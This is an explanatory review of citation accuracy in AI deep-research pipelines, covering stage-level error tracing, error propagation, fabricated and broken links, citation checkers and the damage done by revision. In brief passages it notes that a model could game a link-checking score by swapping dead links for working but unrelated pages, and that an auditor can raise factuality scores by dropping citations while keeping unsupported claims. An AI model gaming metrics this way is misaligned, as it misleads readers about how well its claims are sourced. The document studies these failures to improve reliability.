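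Longer documents and irrelevant material both made the damage worse. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9% on those of about 10,000. In the main experiment, the models also received related documents that they didn't need. Removing these raised GPT 5.4's score after 20 edits from 71.5% to 77.8%, though after two edits the difference was only 0.4 points. This agrees with WebWeaver's result that a model writes more accurately when it receives only the records it needs.

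The number of rewrites also matters. WebWeaver's model writes each section once, so it has few chances to damage correct text. A system that repeatedly rewrites its whole draft to improve style or fill gaps is closer to the 20-edit test, and its last draft may be less faithful to the sources than its first.

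## Tracing errors to the stage that made them

Comparing a faulty sentence with the page it cites reveals the mistake but not the stage that made it, so a developer can't tell whether to replace the model that reads the sources or the one that writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to identify the stage at fault by comparing each stage's output with its input.

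They applied it to MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, the three top-ranked open systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. In all three, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and a final writer, which Hirsch and colleagues call the orchestrator, completes the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters before the final writer edits them.

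### Testing a stage against its own inputs

The test assumes that everything a stage received was correct and correctly cited. The stage passes if it wrote only what its inputs support and carried over the citations. For each sentence, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) works through four checks:

1. It copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
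2. It sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the stage relied on uncited input.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence also carries. If these don't fully support the sentence, its citations are insufficient.

Suppose the final writer receives this note about the clinics: "Waits fell 14% in an uncontrolled 12-clinic trial (E17). A controlled trial found a 3% fall (E22). Staff liked the new booking system."

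| Error | What the final writer produced | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The intervention cut waits by 14% (E17). | The note doesn't give a cause |
| Reliance on uncited input | Staff liked the new booking system (E17). | The note says so, but without a source |
| Uncited output | Waits fell 14% in an uncontrolled trial. | The note's citation is gone |
| Insufficient citations | Waits fell 14% in one trial and 3% in another (E17). | The 3% came from E22 |

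The checks stop at the first failure, so an invented sentence without a citation counts only as a hallucination. A mostly correct sentence also gets that label if it contains even one unsupported detail.

Errors of the other types don't always make the content wrong. AI-Q's final writer correctly paraphrased a note on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter but dropped the citation. Its researcher cited a press release for a $1 billion investment in AI by the accounting firm PwC, then added that this was about 0.5% of annual fee income. That figure came from other pages, which the note didn't cite.

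The method uses a simpler test for verbatim extracts, checking only whether the full page supports the extract as it stands. It skips tables and sentences that need no citation, which under its instructions include inferences from earlier statements. The results therefore provide little evidence about faulty reasoning.

### Following an error back from the report

The judge starts with the finished report and checks each claim that needs a citation against the full text of the cited pages, taken from the system's log. If a claim fails, the judge runs the four checks on the final writer. If the final writer made an error, the trace ends. Otherwise, the judge moves to the stage that supplied the supporting passages and repeats the checks until it finds an error or reaches a source page.

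If the clinic report repeats the research note's claim that the intervention cut waits by 14%, the final writer passes. The judge then compares the note with the extract, which reports only that waits fell, and attributes the error to the researcher.

Hirsch and colleagues found chains like this in AI-Q. In one, a search service summarised several pages about a new US Space Force office and added a claim found in none of them, a commitment to share tracking data. The researcher repeated the claim with the pages' addresses, and the final writer repeated it with three citations. The researcher and the writer both passed because each had reported its input faithfully.

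In another chain, the researcher invented a procedure, with commands, for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud service and cited the real manual. The final writer shortened this to a vague mention of "managed capabilities", which a reader would struggle to disprove, whereas they could have looked up an invented command.

### Error rates at each stage

Hirsch and colleagues took 20 English tasks from DeepResearch Bench and sampled up to ten sentences per task from each stage, for a total of 110 to 200 sentences per stage. The table shows the share of sampled sentences from each stage that contained an error.

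| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summaries of one page | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | none | none |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | none | 61.6% | none |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Stages that handled one page at a time made by far the fewest errors. Extracts can't have citation errors, because each inherits its page's address, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Hallucinations made up 79% of the AI-Q researcher's errors, so about 56% of its sentences contained something its inputs didn't support.

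The models also differed between stages. AI-Q used a small model, Nemotron Nano 30B, for research and the much stronger GPT-5.2 for the final report. MS-Agent used GPT-5 nano for reading, GPT-5 mini for notes and drafts, and GPT-5 for the final edits. A high error rate at one stage could therefore reflect a hard task, a weak model or both. Newer models have since replaced the GPT-5 versions, so current rates may be lower.

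TrajectoryKit allows a cleaner comparison because all its stages used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b. Its error rate rose from 14.9% for summaries of single pages to 50.0% for notes and 92.5% for the final report. This suggests that combining sources is harder than summarising one, whatever the model. The model still matters a lot, since only 0.9% of GPT-5 nano's summaries of single pages contained errors.

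Stronger models also made different kinds of errors. Hallucinations made up only 31% of the errors by AI-Q's final writer and none of the errors by MS-Agent's final writer; the rest were citation errors. In TrajectoryKit, most errors at every stage were hallucinations.

### Why the final writer gets most of the blame

The next table gives each system's citation recall and covers only errors that reached the finished reports.

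| Finished reports | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors traced to the final writer | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors that were hallucinations | 31% | 11% | 95% |

AI-Q's final writer had less than half the researcher's error rate but caused more than five times as many of the errors in the final report. One reason is that the final writer produces every sentence in the report but uses only some of the researcher's notes, so errors in the unused notes don't reach the report.

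Most of the researcher's errors probably did not cause claims in the final reports to fail. About 41 of every 100 claims in AI-Q's reports failed, about 35 of them because of the final writer. Of the 65 claims the writer handled correctly, only about six failed because of an earlier stage. That is roughly 10%, far below the researcher's error rate of 70.8%.

Some of the researcher's errors may also have passed the final check, which uses the full page rather than the extracts and summaries the researcher sees. A detail the researcher adds from memory fails the first test but passes the final check if it happens to be on the cited page.

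The tracing method also attributes more errors to the final writer because it stops at the last mistake. Suppose the research note claims that the intervention cut waits by 14% and cites E17, which doesn't support the claim. If the final writer copies the claim without the citation, the trace records uncited output by the final writer and stops without reaching the researcher's hallucination. Restoring the citation would still leave the claim unsupported. The final writer therefore made a mistake in 84.7% of the errors, but preventing its mistakes would not necessarily remove all of those errors.

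The low recall of the other two systems has different causes. In MS-Agent, 99% of the final writer's errors concerned citations, and some of its reports cite internal notes by identifiers that mean nothing to a reader. A program that replaced these identifiers with web addresses might fix many of those citations without changing the text. TrajectoryKit's final writer often invented a precise statistic and cited a real source that doesn't contain it, an error that reformatting the citation can't fix.

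All these figures depend on the judge's labels. When people labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, the judge's labels matched theirs for 76% of the sentences. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%. Hirsch and colleagues didn't check the labels for the other two systems in this way.

A judge this accurate is good enough to show that AI-Q's notes were much worse than its extracts, but not that two stages a few points apart really differ. Its mistakes may also inflate the share of errors attributed to the final writer, because when the judge wrongly flags an error at the last stage, the trace stops there and never reaches the other stages.

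### Two fixes for AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues used these results to design two changes. The first replaced the research notes with extracts from the pages they cited. The researcher still chose the pages, but its own wording no longer reached the final writer. Each extract also comes from only one page, which makes it easier to cite correctly.

The second change added an instruction to the final writer: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." They tested each change separately on all 50 English tasks in DeepResearch Bench. The figures after ± are standard errors, which indicate how much an average might vary with a different sample of tasks.

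| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without a clear effect on report quality, but the gains could be due to chance. If the versions had run on unrelated tasks, the standard error would be √(3.9² + 4.1²), or about 5.7 points, for the first gain in recall, which is larger than the gain, and about 5.0 points for the second. The strongest result is the 6.5-point rise in precision with extracts, but its standard error is about 3.6 points, so it is still below the usual threshold of two standard errors.

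This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because all the versions ran on the same tasks. Comparing them task by task would remove the variation between easy and hard tasks, but this can't be done with the published averages. That variation is large enough that the original AI-Q had a recall of 58.7% on the first 20 tasks and 64.5% on all 50, a bigger difference than either change produced.

In a further trace, uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the final writer's errors with the instruction, so the model apparently cited more. But total citation errors fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other two types, insufficient citations and reliance on uncited input, must have risen from about 22% to 47%. Some sentences that previously had no citation may now have had an incomplete one.

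The researcher's share of all errors also rose, from 14.8% to 23.0%. When the final writer makes fewer errors, the earlier stages account for a larger share of the remaining errors, so this increase doesn't mean that the researcher's notes became worse.

### Early errors that spread

Tracing an error to its origin doesn't show how many other errors it caused. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (January 2026) examined whole research runs by six systems, including ones from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. They split each run into individual claims and planned actions, then checked these against the user's request and the retrieved pages. Depending on the system, 10% to 15% of claims had no support in the retrieved pages, and another 7% to 21% cited the wrong page.

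These rates are higher than in ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 tasks because two other systems had hallucinated most on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer.

To study how errors spread, the researchers linked each false claim to the false claims that followed from it and the actions that relied on it. Only three systems showed enough of their intermediate work for this. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. In an open system from Salesforce, errors were more concentrated towards the end, with over 40% in the last third.

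The pattern in the first two systems is plausible, partly because most of the systems made less use of pages they found late in a run, even when those pages were more relevant. But an early error also has more time to lead to others, so some concentration at the start would appear even if early errors were no more dangerous than late ones. The links also don't prove that one error caused another, since two similar false claims may both come from the same misleading page.

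False claims rarely redirected the research. In the five systems whose plans were visible, 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions relied on an earlier false claim. If early errors spread widely, they probably do so mostly by reappearing in later claims.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, reached a similar conclusion about searching. They divided 2,790 runs on difficult short-answer questions into steps, and experts marked the harmful steps. Only 2.9% of search steps contained an error, compared with 60.5% of steps in which the system chose between possible answers and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer. The difference is partly due to how errors were defined, since a failed search or a tentative guess counted only if the system later relied on it.

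One of their examples shows how an early guess can persist. A system was asked to identify a snooker match from clues about both players, and it settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking all the clues. One clue was about the year the loser had turned professional. The system used the winner's year instead, which seemed to confirm its guess, and it never considered another match.

Of the successful runs, 36.9% contained a harmful error, so a correct final answer doesn't show that a run was sound. The first error is also hard to find automatically. The best method Wang and colleagues tested identified it in only 24.1% of cases, even though every method had access to the whole run.

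Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, avoided this problem by planting the errors themselves. They altered 346 numbers in the first stage of a system that analyses company accounts, then followed them through three more stages. In their example, a false figure for Boeing's costs leads the second stage to calculate an increase of 8.3%, which the third stage attributes to supply-chain problems. A reader would then have to question the explanation, the percentage and the original figure.

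With no checks, 60.7% of the planted numbers reached the final report. They also became harder to notice. Without access to the sources, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of them in the first stage's output but only 50.9% in the final report.

When a program checked the numbers after each of the first three stages and passed corrections on, 16.2% of the planted errors survived, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end. Singh and Pawar present this as evidence for checking early, but the comparison is unfair because the final check could only flag errors, not correct them. The program also had the correct values to compare with, and the planted errors were large, usually 15% to 40% of the true figure.

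### Why stage error rates don't simply multiply

A simple calculation shows why a long process can be inaccurate even if each stage is fairly reliable. If three stages each preserve 95% of the claims they receive, and their errors are independent, the share that survives is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

so about 86 of every 100 claims reach the report intact. With ten such stages, only about 60 would.

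Errors are independent if an error at one stage doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. In practice, some claims are harder than others. A finding with three conditions is likely to cause errors at every stage, while a date may cause none. Out of 100 claims, 95 remain correct if all three stages get the same five wrong, but only 85 do if each stage gets a different five wrong.

Singh and Pawar's three checks individually missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the planted numbers. Together they missed 23.1%, more than twice the 10.6% expected if the misses were independent, because the later checks mostly caught numbers that the first had already caught.

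Errors can also multiply within a run. If a research note contains the false claim that the clinic trial had a control group, the report may repeat it in its summary, in a comparison with other trials and in its conclusion. A model's own errors can make it less accurate on later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found this in a long series of simple, repeated operations and showed that removing older steps from the model's input reduced the effect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect doesn't depend on the model's size but disappears when the model reasons before answering. Research systems that use reasoning models may therefore avoid it, though they can still repeat an error from a note.

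Later stages can also remove errors by correcting them or leaving them out. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three models revise an answer in turn. In chains of three, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last, while factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. But Llama 3 70B's average unsupported-content score over the whole experiment was also 0.272, which suggests it always came last. The improvement may therefore come from that model rather than from repeated revision.

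Multiplying the accuracy of each stage to estimate citation recall can be very misleading. In AI-Q, 38.0% of sampled sentences were correct in the search summaries, 29.2% in the notes and 69.1% in the final reports. Multiplying these gives 7.7%, but the actual citation recall was 58.7%. The researcher could use extracts instead of the faulty summaries, the final writer could ignore bad notes, and the final check compared claims with full pages rather than with the notes.

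Even when the calculation gives the right average, the number of errors in a single report can be far from it, because one misread page can make every claim that cites it wrong. If errors were independent, almost every report with 100 claims and a survival rate of 86% would contain between 7 and 21 errors. When errors cluster, the same average could come from many reports with almost no errors and a few with dozens.

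## Checking and repairing citations

A system can also check its citations for two kinds of error before a reader sees the report. A fabricated citation points to a source that doesn't exist or that the system never retrieved, and software can block it without understanding the text. An unsupported claim cites a real source that doesn't back it up, and a person or a model has to read both the sentence and the source to detect it.

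### Blocking invented sources

Language models write web addresses piece by piece, like any other text, so they can produce one that looks right but leads nowhere. The simplest remedy is never to let the writing model write an address. In the clinic example, this would work as follows:

1. The system opens the trial report and stores its address under E17.
2. The writing model puts E17 after its sentence.
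3. A program looks up E17 and inserts the address.
4. If the model writes an identifier that isn't in the store, such as E71, the program rejects it.

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores a collection of documents and reports what it finds. The system refers to every source by a short key, so its models should never have to write a full address.

If the store contains only pages the system opened, every citation will lead to one of those pages. But the program would accept "The intervention cut waits by 14% (E17)" whether or not E17 supports the claim, because E17 is a valid identifier. It would also accept E22 where the model should have written E17. Binding records to each point before writing narrows the choice of identifiers, but it doesn't check the finished sentence against the cited record either.

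*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes surveys of academic research. Almost all of its citations (99.6%) matched real papers in academic databases, but the cited papers supported only 63.0% of its claims, according to a judge model.

### How often cited addresses fail

In the test by Rao and colleagues, a program requests each cited page much as a browser would. It counts errors and timeouts as failures, but not refusals of access, which usually mean that the site blocks automated visitors. The table classifies a failed address as stale if an archived copy existed and as hallucinated otherwise.

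| System | Addresses | Failed to load | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
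| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Stale addresses are less worrying because they suggest the system found a real page. The researchers tested reports that already existed, so some of those pages may still have been online when the systems cited them. By contrast, none of the roughly 110 failed addresses from the four GPT models had an archived copy. This would make sense if the models wrote these addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results, but outsiders can't check how the products work.

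How often a product invents web addresses probably depends more on how it handles them than on how much research it does. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research systems invent addresses more often than models that run a simple search (10.7% against 4.8%), but almost three-quarters of the deep research addresses came from Google's product. OpenAI's deep research product invented addresses at a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

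How often cited addresses fail to load also varies by subject. In a second test, which used expert-written questions from 32 fields, 17.4% of the addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited on health care and medicine failed to load, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. The health care rates were lower for GPT-5.1 (7.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (5.3%). Newer models have since replaced all three.

Rao and colleagues tested whether models could correct the web addresses they cited by giving three of them a short program that checks whether an address works. The models answered 435 questions and could replace any address that failed. The share of confirmed broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

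These figures leave out the 10% to 20% of the models' proposed addresses that the program couldn't classify, often because a site blocked it or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 of these unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, about 2% of the addresses from Claude and GPT-5.1 were dead but undetected, a larger share than the confirmed failures that remained.

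A small model, GPT-5 nano, called the program but didn't act on the results. It kept returning addresses that had already failed, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were broken. A program that deletes failed addresses would avoid this problem. The experiment measured only whether addresses worked, so a model could have scored perfectly by replacing dead links with working pages on other subjects.

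### Working links that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. They gave each pairing of a claim and a citation three pass-or-fail scores:

- **Working link:** The page loads.
- **Relevance:** The page covers the same topic as the claim, according to a judge model that reads up to 5,000 characters of it.
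- **Factual accuracy:** The page backs up the claim's facts, numbers and dates, according to a judge model.

Despite its name, the third score measures support rather than truth, because the judge compares the claim only with the cited page.

Among the 11 commercial models, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were relevant. Accuracy was much lower, ranging from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicked a few links to see whether they looked right would therefore be misled. The three open models scored between 24.4% and 51.4% for accuracy and often failed to produce a cited report.

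The scoring rules probably make the accuracy figures look worse than those from DeepResearch Bench. A citation at the end of a passage is treated as the source for every uncited sentence before it. If a clinic report said "Staff liked the new booking system. Waits fell by 14% (E17)", the first sentence would fail because E17, a trial report, doesn't mention the booking system. The rule is strict, but a reader might well assume the citation covers both sentences.

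Each model also probably answered only 30 of the 130 research questions the paper lists, since every success rate it reports is a multiple of 1/30.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table shows the share of claims that passed the accuracy test.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
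| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Accuracy fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop to models mixing up facts when they have too many sources to combine. Longer reports could also lower accuracy if they contain more uncited sentences that the scoring rule assigns to the next citation. Reports written after only two tool calls probably cited few pages, so the high starting figures may be unreliable. The experiment covered only two models, and they responded very differently.

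This result may be compatible with FrankenReport's finding that full retrieval made sections more factual. FrankenReport checked claims against evidence from anywhere on the web, while this study checked them against the cited page. More searching could make a report's claims more accurate but also make the model more likely to cite the wrong page for them.

### A citation check step by step

A check of support has four steps:

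1. **Split the text into claims.** Each claim has to make sense alone, so "It had no control group" becomes "The 12-clinic trial had no control group".
2. **Find each claim's citations.** The checker needs a rule for sentences without one, such as whether a citation at the end of a paragraph covers the whole paragraph.
3. **Reread the cited sources.** The checker looks for a passage that supports the claim and for any condition that the claim leaves out.
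4. **Decide what to do.** The options are to keep the claim, narrow it, cite another source or delete it.

The table applies the last step to four sentences from the clinic report.

| Sentence | What the checker finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Waits fell by 14% in an uncontrolled trial at 12 clinics (E17). | E17 supports all of it | Keep |
| The intervention cut waits by 14% (E17). | E17 reports the fall but not its cause | Narrow to "Waits fell by 14%, though the trial had no control group" |
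| A controlled trial found a fall of 3% (E17). | The figure comes from E22 | Cite E22 |
| Patients also missed fewer appointments (E17). | No record mentions appointments | Delete |

Deleting only the citation from the last sentence would raise citation accuracy, but it would leave the unsupported statement in the report.

The narrowed sentence makes two claims, one about the fall and one about the missing control group. If the checker splits them and judges each separately, it could approve the first and let a later edit remove the second, which would leave the first misleading. The checker therefore has to reread the whole sentence after any change.

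False alarms matter too. Suppose 80 of a report's 100 cited claims have support. A checker as accurate as the judge model in DeepResearch Bench (96% on supported pairs and 92% on unsupported ones) would flag about 18 of the 20 unsupported claims and about three of the supported ones. A checker that was right 80% of the time in both cases would flag 16 of each, so deleting everything it flagged would remove as many supported claims as unsupported ones. A system with a weaker checker should therefore look for another source or a narrower wording before deleting a claim.

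### Checking each paragraph or auditing the draft

DeepSurvey first assigns papers to each section of the outline. After writing each paragraph, it checks whether the citations are genuine and consistent with the assigned papers. If it finds an error, the model rewrites the paragraph using a record of what went wrong. Later, a planning model coordinates a reader, a reviewer and a reviser, which go back to notes and passages from the papers and recheck claims against their citations.

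Nomad audits citations after drafting, in a second pass over each section. For each sentence, a program finds the stored records closest in meaning. The writing model then adds missing citations, removes invented ones and may make small changes to the wording. The published accounts differ on what happens to a claim that no record supports. According to the overview, the auditor may remove the claim, but according to the detailed description, it stays in the report without a citation.

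Checking each paragraph as it is written can catch an error before later sections repeat it. An audit of the draft can compare sections and find the same mistake in several places. But the audit has to find sources for sentences already written, and the record most similar to a sentence may not support it.

Nomad also has a separate verifier that runs before the report is written. It breaks a proposed finding into smaller claims and searches the same sources for evidence on each, without access to the first model's reasoning or citations, which makes it less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes. However, it checks only the short finding, so it can't catch errors the system introduces when it expands that finding into a report.

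Yang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of DeepSurvey to measure how much each part contributes. The last column shows the share of citations found in academic databases.

| Version of DeepSurvey | Citation recall | Citation precision | Real citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63.0% | 56.9% | 99.6% |
| No outline-based writing or paragraph checks | 59.3% | 50.9% | 61.0% |
| No later refinement | 61.3% | 53.7% | 99.4% |
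| Refinement by a simple review-and-revise loop | 59.1% | 51.1% | 100% |
| Fixed database instead of citation-based search | 44.7% | 40.6% | 97.0% |

Without outline-based writing and paragraph checks, the share of real citations fell by almost 39 points, while recall fell by less than four. Badly formatted references were also counted as false, so not all of the 39-point drop came from invented references. The result is still consistent with the idea that these safeguards reduce false references much more than unsupported claims. Because both safeguards were removed together, we can't tell how much the paragraph check contributes.

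The search for papers had a larger effect on support than either form of checking. A checker can only choose among the sources the system has found, so if none of them supports a claim, it must narrow or delete the claim.

Nomad's results also don't isolate the effect of its audit, because Jia and colleagues kept the auditor in every version. Nomad's factuality scores, averaged over 35 reports in each of four tests, ranged from 45.5 to 68.2 out of 100. OpenAI's o3 deep research model scored higher in all four (72.9 to 82.4), and GPT Researcher, an open system using the same main model as Nomad, scored lower (27.6 to 47.8). Jia and colleagues also tried three verifier models in Nomad. With these, the factuality score for reports on health and development written from web searches ranged from 39.7 to 67.8, and the best verifier there was not the best in the corresponding test on AI research.

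An auditor can raise the score by removing a citation that doesn't support its claim, even if the claim stays. A claim scores 1 if a cited source fully supports it, 0.5 if one partly supports it, 0.3 if it has no citation and 0 if its citation doesn't support it at all.

### What revision does to correct text

DeepSurvey's simple review-and-revise loop produced better surveys than no refinement (8.15 against 7.89 out of 10 for content), but with slightly lower citation recall and precision. A larger study of revision found the same problem.

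Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked five deep research systems to revise their own reports. The researchers named one missing piece of content, asked for a change of format, or simply told the system to reflect on the report and revise it. They compared each version with a list of what a good report on the question should contain, and counted an item as broken if the revision covered it less well than the first version.

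The systems carried out more than 90% of the requests for content, but these revisions also broke an average of 31% of the items that the reports had already covered. Revisions meant to change only the format broke 21%.

Citations also got worse. In OpenAI's system, a format request made the share of cited claims with support fall by 9 to 20 percentage points, depending on the question set. When the researchers told Perplexity's system only to reflect and revise, 68% of its new reports had no citations. DR Tulu, an open system, did much better, with changes ranging from a 5.8-point drop to a 1-point rise.

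Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on 75 questions. One turned the request into a detailed plan of edits before the system revised its report. The other gave the revision to a separate model with web search. The table shows the results for requests about content. Its "Support" columns give the change, in percentage points, in the share of cited claims that their sources supported.

| Method of revision | OpenAI: items broken | OpenAI: Support | DR Tulu: items broken | DR Tulu: Support |
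|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, no plan | 29.6% | −22.2 | 25.6% | −4.1 |
| Original system, edit plan | 16.1% | −26.3 | 14.1% | +1.3 |
| Separate model | 10.7% | −30.4 | 9.5% | −8.4 |

The separate model preserved the most content but damaged citations the most. It may have worked mainly from the report and its own new searches, without the evidence behind the original citations.

Repeated revision also undid earlier repairs. By the fourth version, Perplexity's system satisfied 66% of all the requests it had received, down from 90% in the second. Systems broke fewer items when one request listed several changes, which suggests that a checker should send all its corrections together.

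None of the requests concerned citation errors, and newer models may revise more carefully. But a system can avoid much of the risk by limiting what the reviser can change. If the checker flags three sentences in the clinic report, a program can send only those sentences and their records to the model, then insert the new versions without changing anything else. The checker would still need to read the surrounding paragraph, because a narrower claim may no longer support the sentence after it.

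### The cost of checking and what the checker reads

A thorough check can require reading much more text than the report contains. In the original DeepResearch Bench results, Google's product cited roughly 140 claim-page pairs per report. If each page contained 5,000 tokens and the checker read it afresh for every pair, it would read 700,000 tokens, about 27 times the length of an average WebWeaver report. Correction adds to that total. In the address experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed an average of four rounds per question, and GPT-5.1 needed two and a half.

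Reading stored evidence instead of full pages would take far fewer tokens. WebWeaver kept about 600 tokens of evidence per page, so checking 140 pairs against its records would take about 84,000 tokens. Checking against the outline would take even fewer, since the whole outline has 4,900 tokens.

But a checker given only the outline can test whether the prose follows the outline, not whether the outline is correct. Suppose source E17 reports that waits fell by 14%, from 50 to 43 minutes, in an uncontrolled trial. If the outline's analytical point is "The intervention cut waits by 14% (E17)", the checker will approve a sentence that repeats this unsupported causal claim. If the point correctly states that waits fell by 14% in an uncontrolled trial, the checker can catch a causal claim in the prose, but it might still reject the two waiting times because they appear in the source and not in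 the outline.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, provide indirect evidence of how much a checker can miss when it has too little to read. They audited claims by four AI systems that do research, checking whether each claim matched its sources, code or experiments. With a limited set of retained evidence, the audit left 198 of 706 records undecided. A model with web access then looked for more evidence on those records.

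| Result after further search | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 135 | 68% |
| Mismatched | 35 | 18% |
| Still undecided | 28 | 14% |

Deleting every undecided claim would have removed many sound ones, while keeping them all would have kept 35 mismatches. These records concern AI experiments, so the percentages may not apply to reports based on web pages. The records do show that a third verdict, "not enough evidence", is useful because it tells the checker to return to the source.

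A system could use that verdict to save tokens by checking every claim against its evidence record first and opening the full page only when the record isn't enough to judge the claim. If a quarter of the 140 pairs needed the full page, the check would take about 259,000 tokens instead of 700,000. However, the checker has to detect when a record is incomplete. If E17 contained only the sentence about the fall in waiting times, it would seem sufficient, and nothing would prompt the checker to open the page and find that the trial had no control group.

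## How results depend on the model and the benchmark

Most of the experiments so far changed part of a pipeline and kept the model the same. For WebWeaver's main results, Li and colleagues instead ran the same pipeline on DeepResearch Bench with four models, three times each, and reported the averages.

| Planning and writing model | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per task | Report quality (RACE) |
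|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 25.3% | 22 | 45.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 67.0% | 67 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.7% | 153 | 50.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.1% | 217 | 50.5 |

Citation accuracy varies by 67 points, while report quality varies by only five. The RACE formula compresses differences in quality, since a score of 45.8 means that a report earned about 85% of the reference report's grade. Even so, Qwen3-30B looks only slightly weaker on quality scores alone, although about three-quarters of its citations failed. The figures imply roughly 88 claim-page pairs per report, so the problem wasn't that it cited too little.

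Page reading can't explain much of the gap, because GPT-oss-120B chose which pages to open and extracted the evidence in all four versions. The versions differed only in the model that searched, planned and wrote. When Li and colleagues switched the reading to Qwen3-30B and kept Claude Sonnet 4 for everything else, report quality barely changed (50.4 instead of 50.5). They gave no citation accuracy for that version, but the result fits the stage-by-stage traces, in which reading one page at a time produced the fewest errors.

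### Training a small model on a stronger model's runs

Li and colleagues attribute the small model's weakness to trouble following instructions through long sequences of searches and other tool calls. To correct this, they had Claude Sonnet 4 run the WebWeaver pipeline on questions collected from online forums. They kept about 3,300 planning runs and 3,100 writing runs that completed the whole process in the required format, and trained Qwen3-30B on them.

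The small model's citation accuracy rose from 25.3% to 85.9%, well above that of the untrained Qwen3-235B, which is about eight times its size. Its report quality rose from 45.8 to 48.1.

The filter checked whether a run followed the procedure, not whether its citations were correct. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning the procedure, such as fetching a section's records before writing it and copying the right identifiers. The citation score doesn't distinguish between writing E22 instead of E17 and misreading E17, and Li and colleagues didn't break the failures down by type.

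### Model changes and pipeline changes compared

The next table sets these results beside two pipeline changes from earlier sections. All the figures are citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench.

| Change | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebWeaver: Qwen3-30B replaced by Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.3% | 92.1% | 66.8 |
| WebWeaver: Qwen3-30B trained on Claude's runs | 25.3% | 85.9% | 60.6 |
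| WebWeaver: Qwen3-235B replaced by Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.7% | 92.1% | 16.4 |
| ScaffoldAgent: writing score added | 50.8% | 62.2% | 11.4 |
| WebWeaver: only the section's records shown to the writer | 86.7% | 92.1% | 5.4 |

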